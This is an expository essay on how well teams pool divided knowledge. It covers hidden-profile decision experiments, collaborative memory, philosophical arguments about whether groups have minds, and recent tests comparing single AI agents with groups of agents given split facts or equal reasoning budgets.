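All these correlations describe how teams differ from one another. Suppose three teams score 40, 50 and 60 on a problem, and the team with the best directory scores highest. One person with all the same knowledge might score 62, which would mean the best team lost almost nothing by dividing that knowledge among its members, or 95, which would mean it lost a lot. The correlation between team cognition and performance is the same in both cases, because the single person's score isn't part of the calculation.

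A strong correlation therefore does not support the functional claim that good teams use their knowledge about as well as one mind would. If anything, it suggests that many ordinary teams fall short. If every team already made nearly full use of what its members knew, teams would hardly differ in how well they used it, and their directories would have little to do with their results. A weak correlation could mean that all the teams use their knowledge well, that they all use it badly, or that the task needs little of it.

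The correlations also don't show what causes what. Good directories may improve performance, success may make people trust one another's expertise, or a capable leader may bring about both. Experiments such as the one that gave radio builders written notes on their colleagues' skills provide better evidence that directories help. But an experiment comparing teams with and without a directory doesn't include a single reasoner. To measure what a team loses, researchers have to compare it with the full-information baseline.

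## What teams lose when knowledge is split between members

Researchers can measure this loss with hidden profiles, such as the choice between evacuating people to West City, East Town or North Hill.

### A choice between two offices

Suppose three partners in a small firm are choosing between two offices, X and Y. Every merit counts equally, and neither office has drawbacks.

| Partner | Merits of X the partner knows | Merits of Y the partner knows |
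|---|---|---|
| First | Low rent, parking, good light, early move-in | New roof, fast internet |
| Second | The same four | Near a station, quiet street |
| Third | The same four | Room to expand, low heating bills |
| All three together | 4 | 6 |

Three partners each know the same four merits of X and a different two merits of Y, so all three arrive preferring X. If they pooled everything they know, they would count six merits for Y and four for X, and would prefer Y.

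Whether talking changes their minds depends on how much they mention. Suppose each partner mentions any given fact with probability p, independently of the others. Only one partner can raise a given merit of Y, so it comes up with probability p, while any of the three can raise a merit of X, so it comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. If p is 0.4, these probabilities are 0.40 and 0.78, and the conversation seems to favour X because the partners hear on average about 3.1 merits of X and 2.4 of Y.

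Even a partner who remembers everything and counts correctly would know four merits of X and, on average, only 2 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.6 merits of Y. The partners have to mention more than half of what they know for the average count to favour Y. If they also argue for their first choice, and so mention each merit of Y with probability 0.25, the same partner would know only three merits of Y on average.

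### Students and board members

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced this kind of task. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. All three had four bad points each. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the rest, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of A's good points, with a different two for each member.

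Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 percent chose A. Only 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided facts did, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. The experimenters had warned everyone that members might have different information. Before discussion, 67 percent of the fully informed students preferred A, so a single student with all the facts was about 49 percentage points more likely to choose A than a group with divided facts. Fully informed groups did better still, so discussion seems to have helped people who started with the same facts.

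In one version of the task, the way the facts were split between members made B the common favourite, and support for B rose from 61 percent before the discussion to 75 percent after it. Members then remembered more of B's good points, which most of them had already read, but not significantly more of the bad points that their colleagues could have told them about.

A was the best candidate only in that other students had rated A's attributes more highly, and a third of the fully informed students preferred someone else. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes removed most of the room for differences in taste by giving each attribute a numerical rating and paying people for choosing the best candidate. Their groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

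A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with facts divided between members were eight times less likely to find the best option than fully informed groups, according to Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. If this is a ratio of odds, as such figures often are, a success rate of 80 percent with full information would correspond to about 33 percent with divided facts.

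Most of these studies used students, who may not represent people who make decisions for a living. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a similar task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organizations, working in threes. Only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19 percent) chose the best candidate. In a pre-test, all eight board members who saw the complete profiles chose correctly, but they had also rated every characteristic, which may have made the comparison easier.

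The groups were fairly confident in their choice and satisfied with how they had reached it, but neither feeling was related to whether they had chosen well. A real board can rarely check whether it made the right decision, so it could lose this much information for years without noticing.

Some of the loss may come from forgetting, since the board members had to hand back their information sheets before they talked. In Sharika and colleagues' own experiment, people choosing a university teacher could make notes for the discussion, and 23 of 44 groups chose correctly. The two tasks differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that notes help.

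### Why the unique facts don't change the decision

One cause is the arithmetic of the two offices, since a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. Lu and colleagues found that the quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of all the unique facts that the group mentioned, but only 0.25 with the share of the discussion it spent on unique facts, according to Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, likewise found that only the amount of unique information groups discussed affected their decisions. These results suggest that a group can spend time on what everyone knows without harming its decision, provided it also mentions the other facts. *Process gains in group decision making* similarly attributes the failures to too little pooling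 overall and not to a preference for shared facts.

Repetition may still do some harm. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes this harm to a failure to allow for repetition. If three partners each praise the parking at X, a listener may feel that there are three reasons to choose X when they have given only one.

People also defend their first preference. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 percent of groups that exchanged facts before stating preferences solved a hidden profile, compared with 7 percent of groups that stated preferences first. Among the board members, 29 of the 35 groups with an initial majority chose the majority's candidate. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, all seven groups that chose A despite the facts being divided among members had at least two members who already favoured A.

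People's initial preferences affect how they judge new facts as well as which facts they mention. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information and then had them read a record of a discussion in which every fact came out. They hardly ever found the best option. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if they shared all their information.

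In most hidden-profile experiments, the fully informed participants see all the facts before they form an opinion, which complicates the comparison between a team and a single reasoner. Someone who first read the case for option X and learned the merits of option Y a week later might cling to X just as team members do. Part of the apparent harm of dividing knowledge among people therefore comes from learning the facts in a misleading order, which can also happen to one person working alone.

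A third cause is that nobody knows which facts are unique. The first partner may assume that everyone has heard about the new roof. Stewart and Stasser (1995) in effect gave every member a small directory by announcing to groups which member had extra information about which candidate, and these groups brought out more of the unique facts. Nicholson and colleagues list a related 1995 experiment among the few in which an intervention improved both information exchange and the decision.

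Familiarity may also help groups use divided knowledge. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew one another did best when the critical clues were divided. The researchers found that strangers tended to add up their separate opinions, while familiar groups pooled their information.

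Formal discussion procedures have a poorer record. Coffeng and colleagues had some groups assign an advocate to each candidate and others fill in a table of strengths and weaknesses. Three of 21 groups that used a procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of 21 groups that used none. This difference is too small to show that the procedures did harm. People who used them still felt they had weighed the evidence better. Nicholson and colleagues had more success asking groups to imagine that their decision had failed and work out why.

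### Remembering together

Groups can lose facts even when they have nothing to decide. Weldon and Bellinger (1997) knew that people who brainstorm together usually produce fewer ideas than the same number working alone, and wondered whether the same was true of memory. *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups* (Guynn, 2024) describes how their participants studied word lists or a folk tale, then recalled the material either alone or in groups of three. The groups remembered more than the average individual but less than the combined answers of three people working alone. Weldon and Bellinger called this shortfall collaborative inhibition.

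Researchers measure this loss by comparing a group's recall with the combined answers of the same number of people who worked alone, counting each item once. Suppose three people study ten numbered items. Working alone, the first recalls items 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the third 1, 7, 8 and 9. Their 13 answers include nine different items, so their pooled score is nine. If another three people recall seven items together, they do better than the best individual, who recalled five, but fall two short of the pooled score.

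*Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combined 185 comparisons between groups that recall together and the pooled recall of people who work alone. The pooled scores were higher by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.40 after a correction for studies that may be missing from the literature. At 0.54, the average pooled score is better than about 70 percent of the scores of groups that recall together.

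The leading explanation is that one person's recall disrupts another's. If two people are trying to remember a shopping list, one might go through the shop aisle by aisle in their mind while the other thinks of each meal in turn. When the first person says "milk, butter, cheese", the second loses track of the ingredients for Tuesday's soup.

Several findings fit this account. Guynn describes an experiment in which people took turns recalling items. They showed inhibition only when they heard their partner's answers, so waiting to speak did not cause it. In another experiment, inhibition disappeared when each member had to recall a different part of the list. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which inhibition persisted after researchers increased people's motivation, which counts against laziness as the main cause.

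The disruption account is incomplete, however. Hearing an item may also suppress other people's memory of items nobody has mentioned yet. Luo and colleagues found no significant inhibition in pairs of one man and one woman, which the account does not predict.

A group that only has to remember things can avoid much of this loss if each member writes a list before the meeting and the group then combines the lists. Talking would still help somewhat, because people who recall together can correct one another's mistakes, a benefit that a count of correct items doesn't measure.

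### Pilots and couples

Some pairs remember more by working together than they would by recalling separately and combining their answers. Meade, Nokes and Morrow (2009) asked expert pilots, novice pilots and non-pilots to recall flight scenarios, either alone or with a partner of similar experience. Working together hurt recall for the novices and non-pilots but helped the experts. The experts more often repeated back what a partner had said and then added to it. They also knew how flights unfold, so one pilot's remark about the weather could remind the other of a diversion.

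The pilots' advantage came from knowledge they shared. A pilot and a cardiologist might both be excellent at their jobs and still disrupt each other, because neither would know what the other's remarks should remind them of.

Harris, Barnier and colleagues (2011) studied 12 older married couples, who recalled word lists, personal information and events from their lives, first separately and then together two weeks later. Some couples recalled less together than in their pooled individual answers, while others recalled more. Success depended partly on whether a couple used a strategy together. Practice from the first session may also have improved their joint recall.

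It is less clear whether marriage protects people in general. Luo and colleagues found inhibition of 0.75 standard deviations among strangers and 0.45 among acquaintances, but no significant inhibition among couples or friends. Guynn calls the evidence on familiarity mixed and cites studies that found the usual inhibition in married couples. All the couples in Luo and colleagues' analysis were a man and a woman, and older adults also showed no significant inhibition, so the couples' apparent advantage could come partly from their age or from pairing a man with a woman. The 1991 couples experiment provides no evidence on this, because its partners recalled the sentences separately.

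How a pair learned may matter as much as how well they know each other. In *Collaborative encoding with a new categorization task*, people's recall was less organized with a new partner than in the other conditions, which suggests only the new partner disrupted their strategy.

### Groups that beat their best member

Groups do especially badly at recalling lists and choosing candidates, so these tasks give too gloomy a picture of teamwork in general. Laughlin and colleagues (2006) used a code-breaking problem in which each of ten letters stands for a different digit from 0 to 9. The solver tries to break the whole code in as few rounds as possible. In each round, the solver proposes a sum in letters, receives the answer in letters, and then guesses one letter's digit.

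Asking for the sum of all ten letters is a better move than asking for A + B, as a beginner might. The digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so the two letters in the answer must stand for 4 and 5. Few people think of this, but anyone can see that it works once somebody suggests it.

Groups of three, four and five needed fewer rounds than the best of the same number of individuals working alone. Pairs had no such advantage, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three. This is good evidence that a team can reason better than its best member. But everyone in these groups saw the same sums and answers, so they had no divided facts to combine. The result shows what several people can add when they share the same evidence, as members of the fully informed groups did when choosing a student president.

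### When splitting knowledge is cheap

Gupta and Hollingshead (2010) compared groups whose members knew different things with groups whose members' knowledge overlapped. Both did equally well on a recall task, but the groups with overlapping knowledge did better on a reasoning task. One experiment isn't conclusive, but its result is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

Teams lose little by dividing knowledge when a question clearly belongs to one person and that person's answer is useful by itself. If the partners want to know whether office Y has fast internet, the first partner can tell the other two. People also avoid disrupting one another's memory when each is responsible for a different part of the material.

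Teams lose a lot when facts matter only in combination, because a member who knows one of them, like the technician with the worn fan, may see no reason to mention it. They lose even more when the facts everyone knows point to the wrong answer, because the team feels no need to look further.

Overlap helps because it makes one person more likely to know both of two related facts. Suppose three people divide a large body of facts equally, with no overlap, and a problem depends on a connection between two of the facts. The chance that one person knows both is about one in three. If each fact instead goes to two of the three people, somebody always knows both, because each fact is missing from only one person. But everyone then has to learn twice as much.

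That loss grows quickly with the number of fields. Ten fields form 45 pairs. A person who knows three fields can connect only three of those pairs, so ten such people can cover at most 30. To cover all 45, each member of a ten-person team would need to master at least four fields, assuming they all know the same number.

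## Whether a team can literally be a mind

The losses that groups suffer when they recall or decide together don't refute the literal claim that some teams have minds, because a mind can be forgetful and reason badly. Philosophers who defend the claim argue that something is a memory because of what it does, and that it can do this outside a head as well as inside one.

### From a notebook to a partner

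In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees in the mind takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button that turns it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They argue that if the implant's work would be part of the player's thinking, the computer's work is too, because the only difference is whether it happens inside or outside the skull. Under their more general parity principle, a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head.

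Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. They count what is in the notebook as his beliefs because he consults it whenever it is relevant, can get at it easily and automatically trusts what he reads. In 1998, they thought the internet would fail several of these tests for most people.

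A partner could serve as external memory, as the notebook does. Clark and Chalmers quote a newspaper article about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name, and his wife Nell, who rarely forgot one. At the 36 consecutive college championships they attended, she recognized people for him in the crowded lobbies. On this view, some of his beliefs may have been in her head. But that would extend his mind into her without yet giving the couple a mind of its own.

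Theiner and colleagues take this further step with a social parity principle. Under this principle, if a group handles a task through a process that would count as cognitive inside a head, the group itself is carrying out that cognitive process. Groups that have learned to build radios together do what a memory system has to do, which is to store information from experience, retrieve it later and use it to deal better with related situations.

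They also describe a game played by 106 people in 18 groups. A computer picked a number from 51 to 100, each member entered a number from 0 to 50, and the group tried to make the sum match the computer's number. A group can easily overreact. If the sum is 10 too low and five members each add 10, it becomes 40 too high. Over repeated games, some members came to change their numbers a lot and others very little, and the groups got better at reaching the target.

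Kirk Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that the social parity principle can't support this conclusion. If "the same process" means only that the group produces the same results from the same starting information, the principle is false, because a device could match a person's answers without thinking. If it means that the group goes through the same inner steps, we first have to know whether those steps are cognitive, and imagining them inside a head doesn't help.

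Ludwig also points out that "we lifted the piano" means several people each helped to lift it, and doesn't imply an extra agent who did the lifting. "We solved the problem" works the same way. Three people might solve a problem by working on it one after another, each for a lifetime, even though the group never existed at any single moment.

*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* notes that someone who thinks the mind stops at the skull can adopt an opposite parity principle, and that choosing between the two requires first deciding whether minds extend. These are good reasons not to treat parity as a proof. Defenders of group minds have to say more about how a group remembers, starting with whether its memory is more than the sum of its members' memories.

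### Wimsatt's test

The weight of a heap of sand is the sum of the weights of its grains. In 1986 the philosopher William Wimsatt proposed a test for whether a property of a whole adds up in this way. The property must stay the same when the parts are regrouped or swapped for similar ones, vary smoothly as the number of parts changes, and not depend on interactions between them. Wimsatt called properties that fail the test emergent, and they can fail it to a greater or lesser degree.

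We can apply the test to the number of people that a couple like the Woodens can greet by name:

- **Swap the parts.** Someone who remembers just as many names, but of different people, takes Nell's place. The couple know as many names as before, but John can no longer greet his old acquaintances.
- **Change their number.** A friend who knows 500 other guests joins them. This doesn't help until the couple find out whom the friend knows. If Nell leaves, John loses far more than half of what the couple could do.
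- **Regroup them.** Two such couples exchange partners, so that the two people who remember names are together and the two who forget them are together. All four have the same memories as before, but one of the new pairs can greet almost nobody.
- **Look for interaction.** Nell mentions a name, which reminds John of a game, which reminds Nell of the name of the man's brother. Neither would have remembered the brother alone.

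The couple's ability to greet people fails all four tests, so it is emergent. The number of names the two remember is much closer to the sum of what each remembers, apart from names they both know. The earlier example of five colleagues showed the same difference, because replacing one of them reduced the knowledge each member could reach but not the knowledge the group held. The emergent property of a transactive memory system is mainly the ability to find and use knowledge.

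Theiner (2013), in *Transactive Memory Systems: A Mechanistic Analysis of Emergent Group Memory*, argues that we can explain transactive memory as a mechanism that belongs to the group. On this account, the mechanism consists of the procedures by which members collectively encode, store and retrieve information. It depends on what happens in their brains but can't be reduced to it. The group's memory is emergent, but we can still explain it by describing its parts and how they are organized, without appealing to a group spirit. Theiner presents this as a middle position between two old views, that a group is an indivisible whole and that it is nothing but individuals.

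But passing Wimsatt's test doesn't show that a system is a mind. A traffic jam also depends on how its parts interact, and nobody thinks a traffic jam remembers anything. As Ludwig acknowledges, Theiner and his co-authors treat emergence as necessary for group cognition but not sufficient.

### Why a couple might qualify and a search engine might not

Huebner makes a more specific case in *Transactive Memory Reconstructed*, starting from the conventional view that memory depends on representations in individual brains. People store only sparse traces of an event and rebuild the rest from general knowledge, much as a palaeontologist reconstructs a dinosaur from a few bone fragments. John Dean, for example, sincerely gave the Watergate investigation detailed accounts of his conversations with President Nixon. He got many of the details wrong but was right about what had been going on.

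Huebner accepts that memory traces may always be in individual brains, but two people can share the work of rebuilding a memory from them. A couple trying to remember their first date might each offer fragments, and each fragment prompts the other person to add or change something until they agree on a story. Huebner cites research by Harris and colleagues in which some couples who remembered together this way recalled details that neither partner had remembered alone. He concludes that such a couple is a distributed memory system, because what happens in each brain separately doesn't explain the story they produce.

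Huebner contrasts this kind of collaboration with merely using a source of information. Dean used newspaper clippings to jog his memory, but he did all the rebuilding in his own head. Huebner thinks most internet use is similar. In 2011, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported that hard questions made people think of computers, and that people were less likely to remember information they expected to be able to look up. Wegner later wrote that people and their machines had become "a great cybermind". Huebner replies that these findings are equally consistent with people using a tool. A search engine supplies information, but it doesn't build on a half-remembered story to help complete it.

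Huebner allows that a phone could become part of a memory system if it and its owner prompted each other and built up a shared account of their world. Today's conversational AI systems come closer to this than the phones he wrote about, although most share little history with their users.

Many human pairs don't meet his standard either. If one partner acts as the authority, the couple produce a monologue. Repeated corrections or a listener who only says "uh-huh" can stop a story. Huebner also notes that the 1991 experiment with dating couples can't show whether partners collaborated or merely relied on assumptions about what the other would remember.

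Michaelian and Sutton, in *Collective Memory*, distinguish four cases according to whether people interact when they learn something and when they recall it.

| | Recall separately | Recall together |
|---|---|---|
| **Learn separately** | Researchers pool the answers of people who never interact | People study a list alone, then recall it as a group |
| **Learn together** | Friends travel together, then lose touch | The same friends stay in touch and talk about the trip |

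They think the case for saying that the group itself remembers is strongest when its members both learn and recall together. The dating couples learned and recalled separately, so that experiment is closest to the weakest case. Friends who retell their travels and groups that learn to build radios together are much better candidates for group memory.

### Three judges and an inconsistent court

Christian List and Philip Pettit reach the idea of group agents through problems with majority voting. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. Legally, the builder owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the builder broke it.

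| | Was the contract valid? | Did the builder break it? | Does the builder owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge's answers are consistent, the majority's are inconsistent, because the court finds that there was a valid contract and that the builder broke it, yet awards no damages. This can happen even when the judges' opinions aren't unusual. If each judge answered the first two questions at random, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9 percent, would produce this result.

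The court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the first two questions and working out the third from the results. The builder then has to pay, although two of the three judges think nothing is owed. List and Pettit suggest that a group whose procedure keeps its judgements consistent is a genuine rational agent.

The example shows that a group's official view can differ from that of most of its members. But a clerk could apply the procedure to three sealed ballots from judges who had never met. The judges could also trade seats without changing the result, so voting does not look very emergent on the first part of Wimsatt's test. In an online discussion of Theiner's draft *How to Argue for Group Cognition* (2012), one commenter worried that the usual examples of group minds, especially collective decisions, score low on Wimsatt's criteria.

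List also argues that our best theories of markets treat firms as agents with beliefs and desires, so we should provisionally accept that such agents exist. Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, replies that the word "belief" may refer to quite different things when applied to people and to groups. List and Pettit are functionalists, who define a mental state by the role it plays among other states. A person's belief is connected to perception, fear, memory, dreams and much else, while a court's finding about a contract has few of these connections.

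Rupert proposes a practical test of whether two things are of the same kind. Scientists should be able to turn a successful model of one into a successful model of the other by adjusting and extending it, as physicists do when they add friction to the equation for a pendulum. Until somebody does this for people and courts, our use of the same word for both is weak evidence that both have beliefs.

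### Being connected is not being a part

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being connected to a cognitive process doesn't make something part of that process. The heart drives blood through the kidneys, which would fail without it, but the heart doesn't filter blood. Similarly, Otto's notebook could constantly affect what he remembers without any remembering taking place in the notebook.

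Theiner and colleagues maintain that this objection does not apply to group cognition. One reason to agree is that a partner, unlike a notebook, already has a memory, so nobody has to explain how contact with a mind could make paper part of one. But two people who each remember things might still only be influencing each other, not forming a single mind.

Huebner's distinction is the best reply. If Nell only supplies a name, she gives John's memory an input. If a couple rebuild an event by prompting each other in turn, much of the rebuilding happens in their conversation. A critic can still say that the two brains do all the remembering and that speech only carries messages between them. But the two sides then agree on every step of the process and disagree only about where to draw the boundary.

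### Do group states explain anything?

Rupert argues in *Against Group Cognitive States* that, without independent evidence for a group's mental states, we should believe in them only if they explain something that its members' states don't. Suppose Microsoft hires Sally. Members of a committee vote for her, someone sends her a letter and someone else arranges her pay. Adding an intention that belongs to Microsoft itself explains nothing further. "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" may still be true without Microsoft literally having an intention, just as "the average American family has 3.14 members" is true even though no family has 3.14 members.

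By the same reasoning, explanations in terms of neurons might seem to make individual minds unnecessary. Rupert answers that people have independent evidence of their own mental states, and that psychology describes patterns that neuroscience can't easily capture. He thinks explanations in terms of a group's members can make explanations in terms of the group redundant, because both belong to psychology.

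Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, dispute the claim that explanations without group minds are simpler. They argue that group minds add no new kinds of mental state, only more beliefs and intentions, and that even these don't increase the total, because individuals already have an unlimited number of beliefs. Anyone who believes that a house has six rooms, for example, also believes that it has fewer than seven, fewer than eight and so on. This argument is too permissive, since it would also imply that attributing beliefs to a doorknob makes an explanation no less simple.

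Their better argument is that any good account of what Microsoft's employees do must already describe the rules, records and reporting lines that connect them, so calling this organization a cognitive architecture adds no new structure. It can, however, shorten the explanation, because "the company retrieved the information from its memory" can replace a long account of who read which file and whom they told. Talk of group memory is therefore useful, but it need not describe a literal mind.

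Rupert's demand is still a good way to sort the examples. He discusses flocks that divide between feeding sites in proportion to the food, with about 80 percent of the birds going where 80 percent of the food is. Individual great tits already divide their own visits in this proportion, so adding up the visits of a hundred birds explains what seems to be problem-solving by the flock. A couple's joint recall is different because predicting it requires knowing how the partners prompt and interrupt each other, as well as how much each remembers alone.

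### Is the United States conscious?

A test for group minds might also count far too many things as minds. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, and consciousness depends only on how matter is organized, then the United States is probably conscious. The country takes in information, stores it, monitors itself and responds to threats, and its people exchange enormous amounts of information. Schwitzgebel also imagines aliens that behave much as we do but have insects in their heads instead of neurons. Anyone willing to call those aliens conscious needs a good reason to say that the country isn't. Many people would rather conclude that something is wrong with the criteria.

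Defenders of group memory can reply that remembering is different from being conscious. Clark and Chalmers point out that much cognitive processing, including the retrieval of memories, is unconscious even in individuals. Theiner and his co-authors consider one capacity at a time and say that consciousness does not seem to carry over to groups. A crew could then have a memory without experiencing anything. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the literal claim more modest, because most people expect a mind to include more than a memory.

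A stricter definition of a cognitive system would also exclude many groups. Rupert defines one as a set of mechanisms that work together, in overlapping combinations, to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. A person, for example, combines mechanisms for detecting edges, judging distance and controlling movement when walking, catching a ball or pouring tea. An airline crew fits this definition poorly because its members work together on little besides flights. A couple who have run a household for forty years fit it better. Rupert doubts that existing groups qualify.

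### Why the literal claim does not establish the functional one

The dispute doesn't settle the functional claim, but it may matter for other questions, such as responsibility. List and Pettit argue that when a group does something wrong, the blame its members deserve is sometimes less than the wrong warrants, and the group itself deserves the rest.

Suppose two people working separately recall 16 different items between them. Together, they might recall only 13 if they disrupt each other, or 18 if they remind each other of things. Both results depend on interaction, so both are emergent by Wimsatt's test. The loss, called collaborative inhibition, is therefore as good an example of emergence as the extra details that some couples recall together. Huebner also counts it as an emergent effect when one partner's account suppresses the other's memory of related material.

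*The collaborative emergence of group cognition* (Theiner and Sutton, 2014) defends the idea of group cognition but argues that it has benefits only in certain forms of interdependence and in "surprisingly fragile conditions". A team could therefore satisfy a philosopher's criteria for having a memory and still fall well short of the full-information baseline. For example, the three partners choosing an office might literally share a memory and still choose X because nobody mentioned the new roof at Y.

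## One AI agent or several: tests with the same model

To measure what the three partners lose by dividing the facts about the two offices, we would need to know how the same people would have chosen if each had known all the facts. Psychologists can't erase the task from anyone's memory and run it again, so they can only give the full list to other people, who may be quicker or more careful.

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and messages, from the text it has in view, called its context. Researchers can give one agent all the facts, or give several copies of the same model some of the facts each and let them exchange messages. The copies have the same training and ability, so a difference in results must come from how the researchers divided the facts, how the copies communicated, or how much computation each arrangement used.

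### Sixty-five hidden profiles

Li and colleagues built a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks called HiddenBench, which includes the choice between West City, East Town and North Hill. They wrote three tasks by hand and adapted five from research on people. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote another 200, of which they kept 57. They kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80 percent of the time when given all the facts, and at most 20 percent of the time when given only their own share and no chance to discuss it.

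The researchers then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, mostly in groups of four. Single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time, but when the facts were divided among agents, they were right only 30.1 percent of the time, even after discussion.

The selection rule guarantees a large gap before any discussion, so the 50-point difference partly reflects the choice of tasks. The share of the gap that discussion closes is more informative.

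| | Own facts only | After discussion | All the facts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 59% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 15 models at using facts divided among agents. Reasoning well on its own did not guarantee that a model would do well in a group. Groups running GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower than the same model did when it had all the facts.

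### Facts that agents keep to themselves

To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent put all its facts into its first message. On 18 of the tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them, but had failed to bring them up or ask for them. Weaker groups tended to agree on an answer before the decisive facts had appeared, while stronger ones noted when a fact was new to them and asked what else was missing.

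Gentler instructions helped less. On the three handwritten tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 36.7 percent when told that members might have different information, and 46.7 percent when told to share everything. Planting one agent that disagreed with the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3 to 49.2 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent.

A short procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and votes. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the 18 tasks from 3.7 to 80.0 percent, and the scores of two Google models to over 70 percent. This is encouraging because formal procedures had done little for the Dutch board members.

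However, the tasks are small. Four agents who each share two facts per round over two rounds can mention 16 facts, and the evacuation task has only 11. On a task that size, the procedure makes the agents share almost everything they know, but a surgeon with twenty years of experience knows too much to share it all.

Li and colleagues also report that larger groups did worse. Discussion added 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. But they used different tasks for different sizes, with only five for each size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

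These models date from 2025, and newer ones can do much better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test in which four copies of a Claude model chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 voted for the better option in about 85 percent of 400 trials, but groups running the other models did so in only 17 to 36 percent. If a two-two tie counts as a failure, four agents voting at random would succeed 31 percent of the time, so most of the models gained little or nothing from talking. The tasks differ from those in HiddenBench, so the scores are hard to compare directly. Still, the Mythos 5 groups scored only about 15 points below single agents, which suggests that the much larger losses of 2025 are not permanent.

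### Equal budgets for reasoning

A team usually does more computation than a single agent, which can make the team look better than it is. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If five agents each reason for 1,000 tokens, a fair comparison gives a single agent 5,000.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both arrangements the same budget. They also argued mathematically that a single agent should do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team's members write from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

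I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A message can't carry more information about the answer than the material it summarizes.

Suppose the three evacuation sites are equally likely to be the safe one, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The full set of reports identifies the safe site and so carries all 1.58 bits. A summary that always rules out just one unsafe site leaves two equally likely ones, or one bit of uncertainty. The summary therefore carries about 0.58 bits, and the best guess from it is right half the time. A reader of the full reports could write the same summary and guess from that, so having the full reports can't make the best possible guess worse.

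The inequality applies to ideal reasoners, though, and real ones have limited time. The number 8,633 is all the information needed to find its factors, but receiving "89 × 97" saves the work of finding them. The argument also assumes that the single agent starts with all the information the team has, so it doesn't apply to a team of specialists who each know things the single agent has never learned.

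In the experiments, four models from 2025 answered questions that require a chain of facts, such as which river runs through the birthplace of a certain opera's composer. In a sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, a series of agents work through the steps and pass messages on, and another agent writes the answer. In a debate, two agents answer separately and criticize each other before a third decides.

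| Budget for reasoning | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The scores are averages across the models and two sets of questions. With only 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams produced useful reasoning. With 1,000, the single agent was ahead. With 10,000, it still led the sequential team by about four points but scored almost the same as the debating team. On the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did better in a debate than alone. There is therefore good evidence that passing work along a chain of agents reduces accuracy on such questions, but weaker evidence that every kind of team does worse than a single agent.

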